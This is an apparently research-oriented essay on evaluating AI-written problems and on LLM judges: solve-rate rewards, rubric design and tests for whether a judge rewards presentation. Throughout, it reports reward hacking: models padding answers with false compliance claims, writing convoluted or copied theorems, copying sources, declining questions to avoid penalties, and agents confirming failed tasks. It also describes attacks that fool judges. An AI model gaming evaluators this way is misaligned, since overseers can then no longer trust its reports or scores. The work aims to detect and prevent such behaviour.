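Researchers use several kinds of check, each with its own gaps:

- **Requiring the author to solve the problem.** In critique-resilient benchmarking, an author can't earn credit for a question if another model proves its own answer wrong. Xu and colleagues are less strict. If an author's answer is wrong, the problem adds no more to its rating than the average problem it answered correctly.
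- **Comparing the solvers' answers.** When any solver disagreed with the key in the contest of 19 models, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem had a single clear answer and chose the best of those submitted. It excluded 11 of 570 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the check on 414 problems and made the same decision to keep or exclude in 97.5% of cases. Both models could still share a blind spot, and if every submitted answer is wrong, so is the new key.
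- **Adding human review.** Fu and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous problems, had three stronger models answer the rest, and checked the answers by hand. They needed to, because Llama-3.3-70B wrote more flawed problems on the topics where it was weakest.
- **Checking proofs by computer.** A proof in a language such as Lean establishes that a statement is true. It doesn't establish that the statement means what its author intended. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, and kept only 3,323 after GPT-5 mini looked for translation errors that made them impossible to prove.

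A developer can also require at least one verified success. This rules out impossible problems, but it also discards sound ones that no available solver can handle yet.

### Hard for a dull reason

A valid problem can have a low solve rate because it involves a lot of tedious arithmetic. To test for this, researchers can give solvers a tool that does the arithmetic and see whether their errors disappear. Xu and colleagues did this by letting solvers run code while working on problems by the study's four strongest authors.

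| How the author wrote the problem | Errors without code | Errors with code |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| After planning what would make it hard | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| After planning, then revising to make it harder | 25.0% | 21.1% |

In the hardest group, code removed only 17 of 108 errors, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle. Code may help less with other tedious work, such as a long argument by cases, so a lack of insight may not explain all the remaining errors.

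Fu and colleagues list other reasons a model may fail. It may misunderstand a particular phrase, lose track during a long solution or lack a secondary skill, such as the algebra needed for a geometry problem. A developer can test the first explanation by rewording the problem. If the solve rate rises sharply, the difficulty lay in the wording.

### What happens when a problem writer is rewarded for failure?

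Some systems train one model to write problems and reward it based on how well another model, or the same model in a second role, solves them. This form of reinforcement learning uses a solve rate instead of a judge, but the problem writer can exploit the solve rate too.

*SPICE* compares four reward rules. One model plays both roles, and as the writer it takes its questions and answers from documents that it can't see as the solver. The rule that Liu and colleagues propose pays most when half of the attempts succeed:

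$$\text{reward}=\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right),\qquad v=p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the solve rate. A valid question earns 1 if four of eight attempts succeed, about 0.37 if one does and about 0.04 if none do. The table shows the trained model's average score on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Before training, it scored 35.8.

| Reward rule | What earns the most | Average score |
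|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A low solve rate | 40.7 |
| Threshold | Any mixture of success and failure | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | Half of the answers matching the most common one | 43.6 |
| SPICE | Half of the answers being correct | 44.9 |

Rewarding failure alone gave the worst result of the four, though it still improved the model. The 1.3-point gap between the last two rules is small. These scores also measure how much a model learns from the problems. A deep problem that nobody can solve yet would receive almost no reward under the best rule.

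The same experiment shows how quickly a measurement of difficulty goes out of date. Liu and colleagues kept the question writer fixed, and the success rate on its questions rose from 55% to 85% with later versions of the solver. A solve rate is only informative if the developer also reports which solvers made the attempts and when.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes two theoretical loopholes in using mixed success to measure difficulty. A task writer can scramble code so thoroughly that the solver can only guess what it does. If there are two equally likely answers, the solve rate will be about 50%. The writer can also chain easier tasks together. Three independent tasks, each with a success rate of 80%, have a combined rate of about 51%, although none is hard.

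Bailey and colleagues observed a similar problem in practice. They trained one model to write theorems that would help another prove a fixed set of targets in Lean. A theorem earned no reward if every attempt to prove it failed or if it was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, a lower solve rate earned a higher reward. With only this reward, more than 80% of the model's theorems eventually ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The theorems that earned rewards were hard to prove, and they were valid because Lean had verified their proofs, but they were convoluted and of little use.

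The remedy was a judge, which scored each theorem for its relevance to the target and for having a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. The reward was the product of the two scores:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

Multiplying them gives an elegant but trivial theorem a score of zero. With the judge in place, the theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form. The solver would eventually prove an estimated 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the judge. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger.

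The judge stayed reliable throughout the training run, helped by instructions to penalize flaws that the researchers had found in problems from an earlier long run. The researchers expect that a fixed judge will not be enough for the hardest targets.

Another safeguard, introduced in *CompassPlay* (2026), created a new loophole. Because two problems with the same solve rate can teach different skills, *CompassPlay* rewards a problem if learning from its solution would change the solver's parameters in much the same direction as learning from a reference solution. In the Lean experiments, the problem writer was shown the theorem behind the reference, and after 75 rounds 96% of its eligible problems were near copies of that theorem. Under a plain difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1%. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score, which was higher when the two statements shared fewer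 words, suppressed the copying.

### What is left for a judge

Once solvers have measured a problem's difficulty and someone has checked its validity, a judge no longer needs to estimate either. The judge may still have to assess whether the problem is interesting or original, which a solve rate doesn't measure. For example, the theorems with long strings of alternatives were hard and valid, but few mathematicians would want to read them.

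The main way to check whether a problem is interesting is to ask people who have worked on it. The Olympiad contestants whom Mishra and colleagues surveyed also rated four problems each and gave their reasons, and elegance played a large part in what they found interesting. Experts can also compare two solutions to the same problem, and Petrov and colleagues found considerable agreement about insight and elegance in such comparisons. Experts can also grade new problems directly, as the competitive programmers did for *AutoCode*. Before relying on an AI judge's ratings of interest, a developer can check them against these human ratings.

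Originality is partly a factual question, because someone may have published the same problem before. Hu and colleagues used software to search for passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) shared by their generated problems and the benchmarks, and found none. This check can't detect copied ideas. Claude's delivery problem would probably pass it, because the problem restates a textbook exercise as a story about trucks. Recognising the exercise requires someone who knows it or a search that finds it.

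Human time is the main limit on all of these checks. Marro and colleagues needed about 90 hours of work from people with advanced degrees to settle 186 disputes (including those from preliminary experiments), or roughly half an hour each. Those disputes were about specific mathematical errors. Whether a problem is interesting can't be settled by checking for a specific error, and Marro and colleagues warn against extending their method to subjective questions.

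## How can a rubric be written so that claims of depth earn nothing?

A developer may want a judge to score a problem's elegance or originality even after solvers have measured its difficulty, or to score an essay or research plan, which may contain nothing to solve. A good rubric would give credit only for what the author shows, not for the author's praise of the work. Developers can get closer to this by changing the criteria, what the judge sees and how they combine its verdicts into a score. Each change can remove some unearned credit, but several also create new ways to get it.

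### Ask for evidence instead of a quality

The criterion "shows deep insight" gives a judge nothing specific to look for, so the judge may accept the author's own claim of depth. A better criterion requires something that is hard to supply if the claim is false, such as "names the step where the standard method fails and gives an input on which it fails".

Take the task of paying an amount with as few coins as possible. The obvious method is greedy: always take the largest coin that still fits. Suppose an author sets this problem with coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and claims that it needs a deep insight. The new criterion requires the author to name the faulty step, "take the largest coin", and to give an amount, such as 6. A short program can then test the claim:

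1. The greedy method pays 4 + 1 + 1, which is three coins.
2. A search through every combination finds 3 + 3, which is two coins.
3. The results differ, so the author earns the credit.

If the author had given 8, both methods would have paid 4 + 4, so the author would have earned nothing. The sentence "the obvious approach fails here" also earns nothing unless it comes with an amount.

The test proves only that one method fails, which doesn't make the problem deep. This coin problem is a textbook exercise that many programming students know how to solve. An author could also pick a foolish method and call it standard, so the developer should list the standard methods in advance, for example by collecting solvers' failed attempts.

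The same approach works for the rest of the invented rubric for mathematics problems, though each replacement misses something.

| Original criterion | Replacement | What checks it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a non-obvious insight | Gives an input on which a listed standard method fails | A program | Another well-known method may work |
| Has an elegant solution | Gives a correct solution shorter than the listed standard one | An expert or proof checker, then a word count | A short solution can still be clumsy |
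| Combines two areas of mathematics | Points to the steps that use a named theorem from each area | A judge that has to quote the steps | The theorems may be unnecessary |
| Is clearly stated | Several solvers agree on what the problem asks | The solvers | They may share a misreading |

Problem A's boastful note would earn nothing under any of these replacements.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same fault. A customer asks about returning electronics, and the rubric requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". The judge may give a high score to a fluent answer with an invented 60-day limit, when the shop's policy allows only 30 days. The judge is much less likely to make that mistake if a criterion includes the 30-day limit.

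A criterion can also reward the appearance of using evidence. An audit of the rubrics in *NoeVera* (2026) removed six items that gave credit for using a tool even if the system then failed to use the evidence correctly.

### Let a program check what it can

In the coin example, a program decides whether the author earns the credit, so the judge's opinion of the author's prose doesn't matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check as many criteria as possible when training a model to answer questions about images. For each one, a language model finds the relevant value in the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge marks only the remaining criteria.

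The programs in a rubric may check values but not a model's verdicts. Otherwise, a rubric could ask a model whether an answer correctly describes a man in a red hat standing to the left of a bicycle, and a program would then check only that the model had said yes. This would look like a computer check but depend entirely on the model's judgement.

Across 15 tests, the trained model averaged between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. A model trained only with checks on the final answer averaged between 76.4 and 77.4. The method includes several other changes, so we can't tell how much of this gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points came from the programs. However, Yu and colleagues audited the scoring itself and found that program checks reduced the credit given to wrong answers.

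Self-praise also has no effect on a program that measures something concrete, such as the number of words. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model trained against a judge without tools included a claim of compliance in 56 of its 541 answers to instructions such as word limits, compared with one answer from the original model. Its average score for following these instructions fell from 77.0 to 73.8. Models trained against a judge that could run programs produced at most two such claims.

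*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removes the judge altogether. A strong model translates each criterion into a Python program once, and the programs then score every answer. Combining three models with three sets of programming tools gave nine versions for each test. The table shows how often each method gave the better of two answers the higher score.

| Test | Small judge with a written rubric | Programs (worst to best version) | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
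|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 52% | 40% to 53% | 64% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 76% | 67% to 91% | 90% |
| HelpSteer (general requests) | 62% | 58% to 75% | 79% |

The fastest set of programs ran 192 times as fast as the small judge. Dhole and colleagues emphasise the best version for each test, but a different version was best each time, and a developer can't know in advance which one to use. No version did much better than guessing on medical advice.

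Many of these programs can also measure only the surface of a text, through readability scores, keyword matching and word frequencies. A program that tested an argument's logic by counting "because" and "therefore" would have the same flaw as e-rater and might well reward BABEL's nonsense essays. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy such checks without meeting their purpose, but they did not test for this. Code therefore offers much more protection when it tests a result, as in the coin example, than when it looks for particular words.

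### Hide what the judge does not need

Even a judge that can check facts may be swayed by a false claim. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges used tools to confirm that an AI system had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database. One had also seen a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work. That judge deferred to the note and failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is only one case, but it suggests that removing misleading claims is safer than expecting a judge to ignore them.

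Yu and colleagues therefore give each model only the information its task requires. The model that finds values in an answer isn't given the correct values, because it might copy them. The judge isn't given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the text never states. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of a similar error: some judges accepted far fewer empty responses when they weren't shown the question. But without the image, a judge depends on a written reference and can't check any detail the reference leaves out.

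The author's opinion of the work is the most important thing to hide from a judge scoring depth. *TIGER* (2026) trains models to propose research ideas. It rewrites each idea to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. A judge then scores the idea for faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence.

Formatting could also be removed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured four kinds of bias in five judges. Style bias, usually a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose, was the largest and ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Bias towards whichever answer came first never exceeded 0.04.

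The most thorough example of a uniform style comes from economists at Northwestern University. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, wanted to know whether people could tell game-theory problems by professors from problems by GPT-5. To keep writing style from giving the answer away, they had Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrite every problem in two stages:

1. It reduced the problem to a very short summary of its game-theory content.
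2. It wrote a new word problem from the summary, on the condition that the original solution still solved it.

The condition in the second stage protects the substance, because a rewrite that changed the game would usually make the old solution wrong.

Sixty-seven students who had taken game theory then classified 40 problems each and got 50.9% right on average, about what guessing would give. The normaliser may partly explain this result, but Golub and colleagues didn't test the original wording, so it is unclear how much the original style would have helped the students.

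Small differences remained. When students could see solutions and were at least moderately confident, they told the two groups apart correctly 53.4% of the time. One model had written the solutions to all the problems. There was no evidence that students could tell the groups apart without solutions. The clearest measurable difference was that professors' problems had longer solutions relative to their statements, so they seemed to demand more reasoning for each line of set-up. A judge scoring problems for depth should therefore see a checked solution as well as the problem, because the difference may not be visible from the statement alone.

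Removing all framing can also remove real explanation. If a note with the coin problem says that the greedy method fails for an amount of 6, a summary might drop it as commentary, although it is the evidence that the new criterion requires. A very short problem statement can also be part of a problem's elegance, which rewriting would destroy. A safer rule is to remove words of praise such as "deep" and "elegant", keep every checkable claim, and use the original text for any criterion about the writing.

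Developers can also adjust the scores instead of the text. *NoeVera* estimates what each system would have scored if its answers had all been 1,240 words long. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and left the ranking the same, so length had little effect there. This kind of correction requires a feature that a program can measure, and boasting is harder to measure than length.

### Make correctness a condition

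An ordinary rubric adds up the scores for each criterion, so high scores for other qualities can offset a wrong answer. Suppose a developer scores two problems out of 10. Problem P looks impressive, but its answer key is wrong. Problem Q is correct and clear but otherwise unremarkable.

| Criterion | Weight | Problem P | Problem Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A standard method fails | 3 | 3 | 0 |
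| The solution is short | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The statement is clear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score if the points are added | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Score if correctness is a condition | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Adding the points puts the broken problem ahead. The alternative multiplies the sum by a gate:

$$R=m\sum_k w_k\,g_k$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the text meets every essential criterion and 0 if it fails any. Raising the weight of correctness from 4 to 6 would also put Q ahead in this case, but with enough other criteria a wrong answer could again score highest. A gate prevents this however many criteria the rubric has.

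Yu and colleagues use a slightly less strict gate. An answer scores zero if it gets less than half marks on any essential criterion or only partial marks on two or more. A second gate gives zero to answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

A developer can also withhold only the judge's part of the score until a program has confirmed that the answer follows at least part of the instruction. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested this with a bonus for quality. Elegant answers that ignored the instruction could no longer earn the bonus, but the paper's own method, which uses no judge, did better on 10 of 11 measures with one model and 7 of 11 with another.

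A gate can also be gradual. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model that transcribes pages. For some parts of the score, a multiplier falls from 1 to 0 as the output grows from roughly one and a half to four times the expected length. The developers also chose a multiplier over a penalty for outputs that are too short, because a penalty could rank an empty output above half a page of correct text.

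A gate magnifies any error in its check, because a sound text that fails by mistake loses all its points. DeepSeek-V3 made such mistakes when it marked proofs for Gonzalez and colleagues, so a program or an expert should do the check where possible.

The gate also causes a problem in training. On a hard task, every answer in a group may fail the gate and score zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. An ordinary sum of rubric points would still reward an answer that got halfway. A developer can reduce this problem by giving some credit for intermediate steps, as long as a program or expert has verified them.

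### Take credit away for errors and empty claims

Most rubrics mainly reward what a text contains. This emphasis encouraged the medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues to write long answers with more errors. Absence-based criteria can balance it. A criterion for depth might read: "Calls the problem deep, new or elegant without pointing to evidence: minus 2 points."

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) tests a related remedy in training. The usual reward measures coverage, or how much of the desired content an answer includes. Precision is how much of the answer is worth having, so padding lowers it. After training on coverage alone, the share of criteria met rose by 15.0 percentage points for presence-based criteria but fell by 3.2 points for absence-based ones. The method with a precision objective produced nearly the same gain on presence-based criteria and a 5.7-point gain on absence-based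 ones.

Adding a single criterion to a rubric may not be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model that gained 5.5 points for coverage during rubric training but lost 28.1 points on physicians' criteria, as scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same reversal appeared, though smaller, with a second judge. Adding a criterion for whether the content was appropriate shortened the answers by only about 9%.

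Penalties also cause false alarms. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to flag faults in its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags were correct at first. The company then softened its rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge and required several runs of the judge to agree before recording a failure. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a set of severe, artificial failures. However, a test with only severe failures can't show whether the softer rubrics miss milder ones.

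Overlapping penalties, like other redundant criteria, can count the same fault several times. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties as new tricks appear, but uses a model to reject any that overlap with existing ones.

The most serious risk is that a penalty replaces one bad behavior with another. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The training reward included overlap with the documents as an easily computed proxy for faithfulness to them. A format penalty intended to prevent gaming raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only a cleaning step. On medical research questions, models trained this way averaged 0.21 accuracy, against 0.51 for the original model, counting only answers the models stated themselves. A judge without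 the correct answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

The penalty was capped, which may explain the result. If every answer in a training group receives the maximum penalty, subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Answers can then gain an advantage only through the rest of the reward, including the part for overlap.

Penalising the copying itself has a different side effect. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), such a penalty reduced copying, but the share of sentences without substance rose to 67.4% and the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Saying less is usually the easiest way to avoid a penalty, so a developer who penalises unsupported claims of depth should check both that the claims have stopped and that authors are still giving explanations.

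### Mark each criterion separately

A judge can also become less strict when it checks a long list of rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges check 500 conversations between people and AI models for violations of 57 rules, which the researchers had simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each judge checked every rule in a separate request, and then all 57 in a single request.

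When judges checked all 57 rules in a single request instead of one at a time, verdicts changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge. Almost all of the changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, an AI model told a parent that melatonin, a sleep aid, was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all the rules together.

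Liao and colleagues also counted how often a judge's overall verdict contradicted its verdicts on individual rules, given that breaking any one rule should mean failing overall. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57.

Arithmetic may explain part of that growth. If a judge checks 57 rules, wrongly reports a violation of each one 1% of the time, and makes its errors independently, it will report at least one false violation in $1-0.99^{57}$, or about 44%, of conversations that break no rules. So the separate verdicts may not be the right ones, and these rules have no answer key to check them against. However, the arithmetic doesn't explain why verdicts on individual rules became more lenient.

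Leniency may sometimes be justified, because one rule can affect the meaning of another, as in law. For example, if a solution must be both complete and short, the judge has to balance the two. A developer who scores such criteria separately should state in the rubric how they fit together.

Requiring a verdict on every rule within a single request reduced contradictions for three judges but increased them for two, so it was not a reliable substitute for separate requests. Training a judge to be consistent helped, as did rewriting the rules. Separate requests avoid the problem, but a rubric with 15 criteria then needs 15 requests for each text. The experiment tested rules that prohibit bad behaviour, so it mostly concerns absence-based criteria, which a text meets by not doing something. A long list may not make judges equally generous with credit for insight.

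### Can a model repair a rubric?

Careful criteria take time to write, and models often write poor ones. Several recent methods have a model test and revise a rubric. They differ mainly in what the rubric is tested against.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each of 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the task alone. When it saw eight sample answers while writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

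The full method raised accuracy to 73.3%. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, because a criterion that most texts satisfy does little to separate them. It then removes overlapping criteria and reduces the combined influence of those that tend to agree. It also drops any criterion that ranks a weak model's answers above GPT-4o's. This last step is a poor defence against criteria that reward polish, because GPT-4o's answers are probably also more polished.

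**Deliberate attacks.** Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for bad answers that a rubric would reward. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the fault.
3. A repairer changes the rubric to catch the fault.
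4. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

One example rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the error. Problem A would likewise earn undeserved marks under the invented rubric.

Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the method used answers that were not written to exploit the rubric, the figure fell to 72.8%, so the attacks themselves seem to matter. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. But by default, the same model does the attacking, repairing and reviewing,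 and also confirms the faults. If that model mistakes impressive wording for depth, it will not report the mistake as a fault.

Roy and colleagues also use attacks, but on general rubrics that apply to many tasks. Their possible repairs include several of the choices described above:

- replacing an abstract quality with something observable
- stating what the judge should not reward
- caping the score when a text has a particular fault
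- preventing strength in one area from making up for failure in another

The repairs cut the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed how closely judges agreed. But in the same study, only about 30% of attacks succeeded against rubrics from an earlier method, Auto-Rubric. A separate step kept only criteria on which people's preferred answers usually scored higher, which raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

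**Real outcomes.** *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a customer's booking. An agent may write a polished confirmation even though the change failed. The paper's method, RubricForge, revises a rubric by comparing the judge's verdicts with records of whether each task succeeded. The judge then uses the finished rubric on new tasks without seeing records of their outcomes.

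On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts with the revised rubric, compared with 17.3% with a general one. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as often, but the reduction is a third and amounts to only three attempts. The judge's overall agreement with the records did not improve significantly. Records of success are a stronger basis for revising a rubric than another model's opinion, because a well-written confirmation can't change them. For a rubric about difficult problems, solvers' results could serve as the record, but qualities such as elegance have no comparable record.

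## How can an evaluator test whether a judge rewards presentation?

An evaluator can use a paired edit test, which changes a text's presentation while keeping its substance the same, and see whether the judge's score changes. This test can be used for elegance and originality, even though no record of success or failure exists to check those scores against. The earlier experiments with persuasive mathematics solutions and reworded research papers used much the same method.

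### The paired edit test

The steps below are for a judge that scores problems for depth. With small changes they also work for essays or research plans.

1. Collect problems of known difficulty, half of them hard and half easy according to solvers' results, all with checked answers. For essays or plans, use texts that experts have already ranked.
2. Write edited versions of each problem. Add claims of depth to the plain problems, and remove the claims from problems that came with them. Also write a neutral version, which rewords the problem and adds a note that says nothing about its quality.
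3. Show people each pair of versions in random order and ask whether both set the same task and give the same help. Drop any pair that fails, and record how many did.
4. Have the judge score every version several times, in separate requests, without telling it that a test is under way.
5. Subtract each original's average score from the score of its edited version, then average these differences for each kind of edit.

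The easy problem from the first invented example might have these versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | What is the remainder when 1,234 is divided by 5? |
| Claims added | What is the remainder when 1,234 is divided by 5? This elegant problem turns on an insight that most solvers miss. |
| Neutral | Divide 1,234 by 5. What is the remainder? This problem has one question and uses only ordinary whole numbers. |

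The two notes are the same length, so a judge that simply prefers longer texts should reward both. Some judges score any rewritten text higher or lower than the original, whatever the rewrite says. Adding claims in one test and removing them in another guards against mistaking this bias for a response to the claims. If the claims matter, adding them should raise scores and removing them should lower scores.

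A single model other than the judge under test should write all the edits. The human check in step 3 matters because models often change more than they should. In one of the earlier studies of revised papers, people found that only 20 of 30 pairs preserved the scientific content. If the items are problems, the evaluator can also give both versions to solvers. If the solve rate rises when a note mentions number theory, the note was a hint and the evaluator should discard the pair.

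### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator adds claims to 100 problems, 50 hard and 50 easy, and a judge scores them out of 10. These numbers are invented. The claims raise the score by 0.6 points on average, and the 100 differences have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 1.5. The 95% interval for the average effect is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.6 \pm 1.96\times\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.6 \pm 0.3$$

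or about 0.3 to 0.9 points. The neutral version changes the score by 0.0 on average, and removing claims from 100 other problems lowers it by 0.5. The claims are therefore the likely cause.

The importance of a 0.6-point effect on a 10-point scale depends on how far apart the judge scores hard and easy problems. Suppose that, in their plain versions, the hard problems score only 0.8 points higher on average. The framing effect is then three quarters of that gap. If scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, the judge ranks a hard problem above an easy one about 65% of the time. When only the easy problem carries the claims, that falls to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

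The evaluator should also calculate the effect separately for hard and easy problems. Suppose every author makes such claims. If the claims raise scores by 0.6 for both kinds of problem, the ranking stays the same. If they raise scores by 0.9 for easy problems and 0.3 for hard ones, the average effect is still 0.6, but the score gap between hard and easy problems shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

The figure of three quarters is uncertain because the gap of 0.8 comes from comparing different problems. This is much less precise than comparing each problem with itself, which is how the framing effect was measured. With 50 problems in each group, the interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 1.4. Adding unedited problems of known difficulty would narrow it with little work, because nobody has to write or check new versions of them.

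### How many pairs, and how many repeats?

It is better to decide before the test how large an effect is tolerable, and to pass the judge only if the whole interval lies within that limit. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, because a very small test would nearly always produce one. If the effect must be within 0.2 points of zero, 100 pairs are too few, because the interval extends 0.3 points on each side of the measured effect. Even if the measured effect were zero, the test would need about 216 pairs.

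Repeated scoring helps less than extra pairs do. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the judge's scores when it marks the same text again and again, $\tau$ the real variation in the effect from one problem to another, and $r$ the number of times the judge scores each version. The variance of the differences is then

$$s^2=\tau^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{r}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\tau^2$ is 1.75, four repeats give the example's standard deviation of 1.5 and its interval of ±0.29. One repeat would widen the interval to ±0.38, and a thousand would narrow it only to ±0.26.

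Scoring the same answer several times shows whether a judge is stable. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, this check is the first of three parts in the guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Large swings between repeated scores suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. However, a judge can be stable and still add 0.6 points for a boast every time, so a stability check can't replace the paired edits.

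Testing a single ordinary boast also underestimates what an ambitious author could gain. To estimate the worst case, the evaluator can have a model write ten different notes for each problem and keep the one that scores highest. The judge should then score that note again, because the highest of ten scores is partly luck.

### Answers that should earn nothing

The easiest additional check is to give the judge answers that contain no solution to the question, since no expert has to mark them. A useful set would include a blank space, a punctuation mark, an opening phrase with nothing after it, a good answer to a different question, and an outline that only promises content. It should also include a bare claim such as "This answer meets every criterion", since models have learned to write such claims during training.

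The evaluator first has to work out what score a perfect judge would give. The blank page in the first section scored 0.2 under the usual formula because it contained no factual error, so that credit resulted from the formula. Any credit beyond a perfect judge's score is the judge's mistake.

Evaluators should test these empty answers on many kinds of question, because judges that reject nearly all of them on one set can accept many on another. Even if a judge rejects all 100 empty answers in a test, its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 4%. That rate may be tolerable in a one-off evaluation, but training can run through hundreds of thousands of answers and reinforce the few empty ones the judge accepts.

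### A sample marked by experts

A judge could pass both tests and still be useless, for example by giving every real answer a 5. To find out whether it recognises quality, the evaluator needs to compare its scores with marks from experts.

The second part of Google's guidance concerns this comparison. Lagonsin reports that Google recommends measures that correct for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are sound. Suppose that 90 of 100 solutions are sound and the judge passes all 100. It agrees with the experts 90% of the time without having found a single error. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

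$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9, so $\kappa$ is 0. A judge that passed the 90 sound solutions but rejected five of the ten flawed ones would have 95% agreement and a $\kappa$ of about 0.64.

For scores on a scale, the average distance from the experts' scores is easier to interpret. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, used this measure to compare several ways of setting up a judge. It tested five models on four collections of expert-marked texts. The table shows the average error as a share of the marking scale for two of the collections, 235 school essays and 48 answers to specialist biology questions. On the six-point essay scale, an error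 of 0.134 is about two thirds of a point.

| Marker | Essays, one rubric | Essays, rubric split into subcriteria | Biology, one rubric | Biology, each item marked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| People without expertise | 0.159 | not tested | 0.187 | not tested |

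Dev and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric in a single request by default, but Google suggests a separate evaluator for each criterion so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. The RAND results leave open which approach is better, because a model wrote the essay subcriteria and the extra error may come from poor criteria rather than from splitting. In biology, where experts supplied the separate items, splitting helped the smaller models and seemed to hurt the larger ones slightly, but with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance.

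More importantly, average error doesn't measure sensitivity to presentation. A judge that scores texts a point too high or too low at random would have the same average error as one that scores every boastful text a point too high and every plain text a point too low, but only the second rewards boasting. An evaluator choosing between one request and many should therefore run the paired edit test on both arrangements.

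The bottom row of the table gives a reason to be careful about using cheap human markers. Three administrative assistants marked the essays, and three research assistants with little background in biology marked the biology answers. In RAND's most cautious comparison, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays, a clear difference, and 1.5 points lower in biology, which could be chance. Six people are a small sample, but if non-experts' marks differ from the experts' more than the judge's do, they are a poor standard for correcting the judge.

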